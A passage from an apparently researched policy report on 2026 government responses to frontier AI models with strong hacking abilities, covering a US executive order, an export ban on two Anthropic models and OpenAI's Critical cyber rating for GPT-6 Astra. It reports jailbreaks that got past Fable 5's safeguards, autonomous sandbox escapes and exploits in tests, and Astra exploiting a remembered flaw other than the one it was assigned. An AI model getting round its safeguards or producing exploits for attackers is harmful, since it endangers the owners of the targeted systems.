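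Britain did not impose obligations on developers in response to the evidence. By September 2026 the government had introduced no frontier AI bill, and AISI still depended on companies sharing their models voluntarily. Its access also depended on the US government, whose export order on Anthropic's newer models cut AISI off from Mythos in June, according to Straight Arrow.

A British law could have required Anthropic to share a model with AISI before offering it to British customers, but it could not have made the company offer the model in Britain or overridden an American ban on exporting it.

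### Which responses reduced the risk

The case for having prevented harm is strongest for Project Glasswing, because its partners could repair the software that attackers would target. Mozilla fixed more than 400 security bugs in Firefox in April with the model's help, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. By Anthropic's own count, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly two months, but that count doesn't show how many were repaired.

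The restriction on access gave those partners only a little time. GPT-5.5 was already close to the earlier version of Mythos Preview by May, and Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, on 9 June. More than 100 security specialists and executives wrote that month that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking the government to lift the export order, so they had a reason to play down the danger, but AISI's results for GPT-5.5 partly support their claim.

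Of the government responses, CISA's directive is the most likely to reduce risk because it requires agencies to fix flaws that attackers are already using. Its benefit depends on whether agencies with fewer security staff can meet the deadlines. AISI's tests reduced risk only indirectly, by showing officials and companies which defences to improve.

Officials passed the warning on at the Treasury meeting and in the Five Eyes statement. The meeting may have led banks to patch faster, but no public evidence shows that it did. Bessent and Powell could have asked each bank how long it took to fix a serious flaw, then sent examiners three months later to check whether that time had fallen. This would have required enough examiners but no new law.

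Anthropic widened access again on 6 October by expanding its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers. The program lets security professionals apply to use models with fewer safeguards against hacking requests. It includes Mythos 5.1, and existing Glasswing members will move into its Specialized Access tier.

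## The US executive order of June 2026

The Mythos warning also influenced White House policy. On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced the model, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directed officials to set up a voluntary process for developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes the order as the administration's first action to directly address the national security implications of advanced AI.

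### The signing that Trump called off

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that he rejected it hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Lennett also covers reports of pressure from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

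CBS News reports that Trump's stated reason was that he did not want the federal government to slow innovation. Sacks may have persuaded him of this, so the two accounts do not conflict. Sacks had taken the Mythos warning seriously in April, which suggests that he accepted the danger but disliked the proposed remedy.

The plan had weakened over several drafts. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review compulsory. The version Trump rejected in May was voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the final order cut this to 30. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls this cut the most significant change and attributes it to a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

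The shorter review period mattered to developers because they release models so quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview, so a 90-day review of one model could have still been running when the next was released. Thirty days is enough for many cyber tests. UK AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview within ten days of the announcement, though it may have started testing earlier. A laboratory trial with novices would take much longer.

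### Defending federal systems

The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), starts with the government's own computers. Trump gave the Pentagon, CISA and the committee that oversees national security systems 30 days to act on cyber defence. CISA issued its three-day patching directive eight days later. The order also requires CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including access to the most capable models where appropriate.

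Trump provided no new money for this work. He told the budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes had funds to spare for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities, and told the government's personnel office to expand a hiring scheme for cybersecurity specialists. CISA took on more work after losing over a third of its staff.

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. If ten companies used AI models to search the same open-source program for flaws, its volunteer maintainers might receive ten reports of one flaw, along with dozens of false alarms. A clearinghouse could divide up the searching, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which patches should go out first.

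A central list of unpatched flaws would also be valuable to spies and criminals. The NSA, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects American systems, advises the Treasury on the clearinghouse. Trump's order does not address whether agencies could keep a flaw secret in order to exploit it themselves, and companies may hesitate to report flaws until they know.

### Prosecuting people who misuse AI

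Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit other crimes during a break-in. He named existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and created no new offence. This part of the order deals most directly with misuse, because it targets the attacker rather than the model or its developer.

Prosecution can deter criminals who live in the United States or in a country that would extradite them. It would do much less to deter a group like GTG-1002, which Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. American prosecutors can charge foreign government hackers but can rarely arrest them.

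### How a model becomes covered

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director designates these models after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn that its model has crossed the threshold without seeing every test.

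Classifying the tests makes sense because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the government most. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with no outside check.

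Designation identifies the models that participating developers may give the government for up to 30 days before giving them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, but it has no automatic consequence. Developers and officials can then choose those partners together. Under the signed text, the 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the public release, as news reports often say. The public release may come weeks or months later. If a developer releases a model to everyone at once, there is no separate partner release date from which to count the 30 days.

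Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause does not remove powers that officials have under other laws.

### CAISI's existing agreements

The government was already testing models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 CAISI, under its earlier name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on testing models and reducing the risks. CAISI later reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

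CAISI can use this access to look for dangerous capabilities and tell the developer what it finds, but cannot use it to delay a release. In late 2024, CAISI and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both sets of tests covered biology and hacking.

The June order adds a secret threshold, a fixed maximum period and a government role in choosing early users. It also gives more authority to the national security agencies. The order does not mention CAISI. It requires consultation with CAISI's parent body, NIST, about the benchmark and framework, but does not list NIST among the bodies that advise the NSA director on designating a model.

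The new system may still have changed little for companies already working with CAISI. On 4 August, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way.

### Biology is missing

The order does not mention biology, chemistry or pathogens. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, and the instruction to prosecutors covers only crimes involving access to computers. Laws against biological weapons still apply to anyone who uses AI to make one, but Trump did not tell prosecutors to give those cases priority.

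A model could therefore guide a novice through growing a virus and still fall below the threshold if it were poor at hacking. General-purpose models often improve in both areas together, so the NSA's test will probably cover many of the models most capable in biology. It is much less likely to cover a specialised tool for designing proteins or viral genomes, which may have no hacking ability. Biden's 2023 order covered both dangers and set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

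Officials could still examine the biological abilities of a model they received because of its cyber score, if the developer agreed. They could also do so through CAISI's agreements. But a developer's biological warning does not start the order's process. Anthropic published its warning about Mythos 5 and chemical and biological weapons a week after Trump signed the order, which did not require any agency to respond.

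### The framework that stayed private

On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework for the voluntary review was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials briefed a small group of companies the next day and said they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it.

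Trump had required only the benchmark to be classified, so keeping the framework private was a separate decision. The Croatian site tportal reports that an official told Axios the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified (*Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*).

Accounts differ on how much the largest developers knew before the briefing. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. Semafor's sources said on the day of the briefing that these companies had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be right if officials had changed the draft or shown the companies only part of it.

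Most of what is publicly known comes from people familiar with the briefing. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives these reported terms:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but one source said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
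- Developers should submit a version as close to launch as possible.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed records of who uses it and limits on access by the developer's own employees.

"National-security risk" could include biology, which would make the framework broader than the order's benchmark. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

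Testing a version close to launch shows officials roughly what customers will get, but the developer then hears about any serious problem late, when a fix would disrupt its plans most. The limits on employees could also slow developers' own research, because they use their newest models for it and might lose access to their best coding model for a month.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Officials are particularly worried about Chinese open-weight models, and the US could not use a month-long review to recall one that people had already downloaded. The omission also leaves American companies that release open models unsure whether they can submit them for review. They might avoid some delay, or they might lose customers who prefer models that the government has examined.

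### Who joined, and which models officials reviewed

Nolan reports that the companies at the August briefing, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. The administration has not published a list of participants. Agreeing to the arrangement does not mean that a company has submitted a model, and neither the companies nor the government has to disclose reviews or their results.

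GPT-6 Astra is the clearest known case of a model submitted for review under the framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted it and called the process "productive", CBS News reports. He did not give the results. According to a press report, officials had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete. This suggests that Anthropic was also taking part, but does not show that any of its models had been through the framework.

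In September, more than two dozen organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House to release the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to request government records. The framework was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked about industry influence on it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

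By then the White House had also announced another executive order and a voluntary accord with developers (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). On 3 December, officials and the signatories set dates for outside auditors and internal controls (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Those controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a different problem from deliberate misuse.

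### One model's path under the order

A developer might finish a closed model that is very good at writing exploits and plan to give it to 40 security companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. Under the signed text, the developer could decline at every point.

| Stage | What the order provides | How the developer can decline |
|---|---|---|
| January: asking for a decision | The developer can ask officials whether the model is covered | It does not ask, and officials cannot use the order to demand the model |
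| January: testing | Officials run the classified benchmark and the NSA director decides | It stops cooperating before the tests are finished |
| From 30 January: early access | The government can have the model for up to 30 days before partners receive it | It refuses, or offers ten days instead |
| February: choosing partners | The developer and officials can choose the early users together | It keeps its own list of 40 companies |
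| 1 March: release to partners | Officials have no power under the order to stop it | It goes ahead, even if officials object |
| 1 May: public release | Officials have no power under the order to stop it | It goes ahead without making changes they requested |

If officials find in February that a simple trick defeats the model's safeguards, the order does not require the developer to fix the problem or tell its customers. A sensible company would probably fix it anyway, to avoid lawsuits and a public disaster. The review would then have reduced the risk despite having no legal force, but only because the company chose to submit the model.

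Refusing could be harder in practice than it appears in the table. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls against two Anthropic models. On 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The framework was not yet finished. In the letter, five Democratic senators complained about an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach". They asked what legal authority officials rely on when they informally request changes to a model, particularly if a company expects a penalty for refusing. They also asked how a company could challenge a decision. The order gives developers no right to sue over a designation.

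### Is a voluntary scheme enough?

Speed is the best argument for the voluntary scheme. Officials completed the framework less than four months after the Mythos announcement, if the White House's account is right. When Biden left office, nearly 15 months after signing his order, his Commerce Department had not finished its reporting rule. A compulsory review would probably have needed a new law, and Trump had refused to sign even a voluntary scheme with a 90-day period. BGR, whose clients may include companies with an interest in light regulation, calls the result a "workable starting point".

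A voluntary scheme can also work well when only a few companies make the most capable models and all of them want good relations with the government. Companies can share sensitive information more freely with officials who aren't looking for violations. Developers had already agreed to let CAISI test unreleased models, though no law required it.

But developers are least certain to cooperate when a review matters most. A developer that is confident in its safeguards loses little by submitting a model, while one that expects bad results or is racing a competitor to launch has more reason not to. Publicity could embarrass developers that don't submit, but the reviews are secret, which removes most of that pressure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, compares the framework with bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know how the government defines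 a violation.

Others fear that the scheme is compulsory in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that officials could use their role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this a practical concern, and the order contains no criteria for choosing the partners.

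The complaints that the scheme binds no one and that it can coerce companies may both be correct. Under the same law, a company on good terms with the White House could skip a review without consequences, while one that had angered officials might feel unable to refuse.

Secrecy may also favour the largest developers. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these developers have seen rules that smaller and open-source companies have not. Most small companies do not make models near the frontier, so this affects fewer of them than the criticism implies. But a company about to release its first frontier model would have to decide whether to join the scheme without being able to read its terms.

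Officials could fix some of these problems without waiting for Congress. They could release the framework's procedures and a list of the models reviewed while keeping the benchmark classified. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances check the NSA's assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These changes would make the reviews easier to trust, but a developer could still decline a review.

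## The export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models. Anthropic had judged both models safe to release in the form it had chosen. Unlike in the earlier cases, the government considered the danger greater than the developer did.

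### The release and the tests before it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version, and Anthropic routed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology from it to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Anyone who fully defeated Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have a model close to Mythos 5.

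Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one kind of task, and thought someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It kept customers' data for 30 days to help it detect and stop jailbreak attempts.

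The results were less reassuring than this summary suggests. According to the blog thezvi, the models' system card recorded that UK AISI had demonstrated a substantial jailbreak and reported progress towards a universal one. Anthropic's claim was accurate, but an official who knew about UK AISI's findings had reason to question how long it would stay accurate.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved its deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If that is right, officials changed their minds within three days.

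### The afternoon of 12 June

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*. On 12 June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told Anthropic to take down its latest models that day or face a ban on foreign users. A source close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and received no details of the risk.

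Trump approved the ban, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. News Times (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave foreign nationals access without a licence. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening and left its other models running.

### How export law can reach a model on the internet

US export controls apply to technology as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually publishes rules that bind every exporter, but it can send a single company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that certain transactions now require a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

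Under the deemed-export rule, the government can restrict any "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If a factory in Ohio shows an Indian engineer a controlled manufacturing process, the law treats this as an export to India, because she could take the knowledge home. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign.

It is much less clear that using a chatbot involves a release. The user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS has said potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

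BIS had also concluded, in three advisory opinions published between 2009 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce could reply that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers to a vast number of questions. It could also argue that some answers, possibly including working exploit code, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein explains that this argument justifies a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters cannot be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

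Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Lutnick also cited a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That rule matches the fear he expressed in the letter, but it does not obviously support a ban that also applied to civilians in countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

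Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before a court had settled whether remote access is an export.

### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

A typical online account is linked to an email address and a payment card, neither of which establishes citizenship or immigration status. An internet address gives only a rough location, and a French student in Boston may share one with the American at the next desk. Even knowing that a user is French would not be enough, because a French citizen with permanent residence in the United States would be allowed to use the model. Business users are even harder to check, since Anthropic may know that a bank is its customer without knowing which employee wrote a question.

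Anthropic said it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The company said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Asking them to upload passports would have taken far longer than an evening. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein notes that these might include researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

The letter's ban on foreign use therefore stopped all use in practice, which gave officials the complete withdrawal they had asked for that afternoon.

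### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, set out the government's case in a public statement that thezvi reproduces. He wrote that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak "allowing operability of a cyber weapon" and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own Claude Haiku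 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself and wanted its product back on sale. But Hindustan Times reported that independent security researchers who analysed Amazon's report also concluded that Amazon had not fully jailbroken the model or used it to write the code needed for an attack. The comparison does not settle whether a technique that gets past a filter for an easy flaw would also work for a difficult one that weaker models would miss. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, complained that the government had published no technical finding that could be used to judge such claims.

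Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to cooperate may describe the same conversation that Anthropic found unreasonable. An official who thinks a risk is grave could see a company as obstinate for declining to withdraw a product within 90 minutes, even if nobody has explained the risk to the company. The two sides also disagreed about how quickly Amodei came to the phone. Some officials were frustrated that they could not reach him immediately, while a source close to Anthropic said he was on the line within an hour.

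Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said that assessing models was CAISI's job and that BIS had not needed to consult other departments formally. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public record does not show what CAISI had concluded before Lutnick sent the letter.

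### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, including Nicholas Carlini, the researcher who had advised his colleagues in March not to release Mythos yet. After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. He allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies named in an annex, and to their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access.

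The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5 became available again first, although it had fewer safeguards. Officials could examine a list of the 100 organisations that would use Mythos 5, but they had no similar control over who used Fable 5.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

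- look for security risks and deal with them proactively;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Other developers could still decline the voluntary review, but Anthropic now risked renewed restrictions on its newest products if it stopped cooperating.

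Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, help from its staff, and computing power for joint research.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, and its dispute with the Pentagon arose over a $200 million contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, which would have removed Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove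 Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Pentagon also barred contractors from using those products in its work.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the designations as unlawful and retaliatory. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic, which was not "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

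On 25 September, appeals judges in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation. They said the law behind it did not require a bad motive, and they found it enough that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models. Anthropic has challenged that decision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Both rulings came after the export order and concerned a different dispute.

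### Did the quarrel shape the order?

There are reasons to suspect that it did. Trump, who approved the order, had told agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products. Two days after the order, Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. His post shows that he welcomed the order but not that he had any part in it. Rozenshtein also cites reporting that officials had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities.

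Several facts suggest that the order was not retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The complaint came from Amazon, which had invested some $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, though Amazon also sells rival models. The Treasury and Cairncross had been trying to get access to Mythos two months earlier, which would be surprising if the government wanted to destroy Anthropic. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days. On 26 June, OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon, limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

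The security concern was probably genuine. The earlier dispute could still have made officials less willing to believe Anthropic when it called the flaw minor, and quicker to use legal force against it, whereas they had made a request of OpenAI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said the government and the company "clearly have an inability to communicate effectively with each other". No public document shows how much the dispute mattered.

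### The objections, and the case for speed

Krikorian mainly objected that the government had published no threshold and offered no way to contest its decision. Without a standard, a developer cannot know which flaws will get its product recalled. Anthropic argued that treating every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would halt new releases across the industry, since no company can prevent all such jailbreaks. The R Street Institute asked whether the government now had a kill switch it could use whenever anyone reported a vulnerability. A competitor could abuse such a system by reporting flaws in a rival's model.

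The annex to the second letter also let officials choose Anthropic's customers. A company named in the annex could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its software, while a competitor not named there had to wait. Semafor reports that European officials and other American allies were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

Chinese developers may have gained, too. Around the time of the ban, Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code and Z.ai released GLM-5.2, both of which anyone could download. Krikorian conceded that these models had not been shown to match Mythos, but a foreign company that had lost access to Fable 5 overnight had a new reason to consider them.

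The security specialists who petitioned against the ban argued in part that defenders had lost a tool. The size of that loss is uncertain. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had fixed 97 of the flaws. These projects were already short of people to repair known flaws, so losing a better way to find new ones for 18 days may have done them little harm.

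In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless finds the government's case persuasive. She calls a sweeping suspension the conservative choice, because officials can stop the export first and judge the technical merits later. On 12 June they could not be sure that the bypass would stay narrow. If it proved serious, a hostile intelligence service could have collected exploits that a later ban could not recover. Officials could restore access if the bypass was minor, although their mistake would have harmed customers and Anthropic.

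That reasoning supports a pause of a few days better than an 18-day pause. It also supports the ban on Fable 5 better than the ban on Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted users. According to Semafor, officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, which may explain why the order covered Mythos. If so, Amazon's report was only part of the reason for the order.

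### Should a developer still warn?

A developer could conclude from this episode that it is safer to say less about its models' risks. Sacks used Anthropic's warnings about Mythos to argue that the company could not call a jailbreak minor. Days before the order, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. His critics could say that he had got what he asked for, though without those protections.

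Even if Anthropic had said nothing about the danger, Amazon could still have called the Treasury, and British testers had already published evidence of what Mythos Preview could do. A developer that had hidden the danger would have faced the same officials with less credibility. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June executive order. That gives companies a reason to talk to officials before a launch, but Anthropic says it did so with Fable 5, and this did not protect it from the export order.

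The two sides had no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. Officials might disagree with those scores, but they and the company could then test the same claims.

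A developer could also prepare a response short of a full shutdown. Anthropic was already sending some cybersecurity questions from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. If it had been able to redirect all of them within the 90 minutes, it could have offered to do so while it and officials examined the report, and kept Fable 5 available for other questions.

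## GPT-6 Astra's critical cyber rating and the response in Washington

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest danger rating in its own safety framework. Two days later it began releasing the model with the strongest hacking functions restricted. According to OpenAI, government reviewers had asked for no changes. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that the company considered safe to release.

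### What "Critical" means

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, and it gave the same rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

- find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits, without human intervention;
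- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

A hardened system has extra defences that limit what an intruder can do with any one flaw. A modern browser, for example, runs web pages in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the computer, so an attacker may need one flaw to take over the page and another to escape the sandbox. The small, weakly defended networks that Claude Mythos Preview could take over in April were much easier targets.

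The Critical cyber threshold concerns what a model can do without human guidance, whereas the lower biological thresholds concern how much a model helps a person with basic training. If a model meets the cyber threshold, an attacker who got past its safeguards might need little skill beyond naming a target. OpenAI bases the rating on the model's abilities "with the right tools and access", so it doesn't describe what an ordinary customer can get the model to do.

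A Critical rating also requires OpenAI to protect a model during development, when it could already cause damage inside the company or be stolen.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had concluded this only the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

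Three weeks later, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. They wrote that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) stated that the company now believed Astra met the threshold. OpenAI had moved from doubt to a firm rating in 25 days, whereas Anthropic took 16 months and several models to make a similar change on its lower biological threshold. Cyber tests can give a firmer answer because a developer can let a model attack a copy of a real browser in a laboratory and see whether the exploit works, while nobody can safely do the same with a biological weapon.

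### How strong the evidence was

OpenAI's most persuasive evidence came from tests in which its experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it hints. They gave it a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model broke out of a widely used browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official version, and it did so in another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a previously unknown flaw in an operating system and exploit it to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

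Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which models write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs code on web pages, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws. In one case it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two zero-day vulnerabilities that nobody had asked it to find.

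The security company Irregular tested Astra independently. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results weaken the claim that Astra can defeat "many" hardened systems, because OpenAI describes only two such successes in any detail. They don't contradict the successes OpenAI reports, since the targets may have differed.

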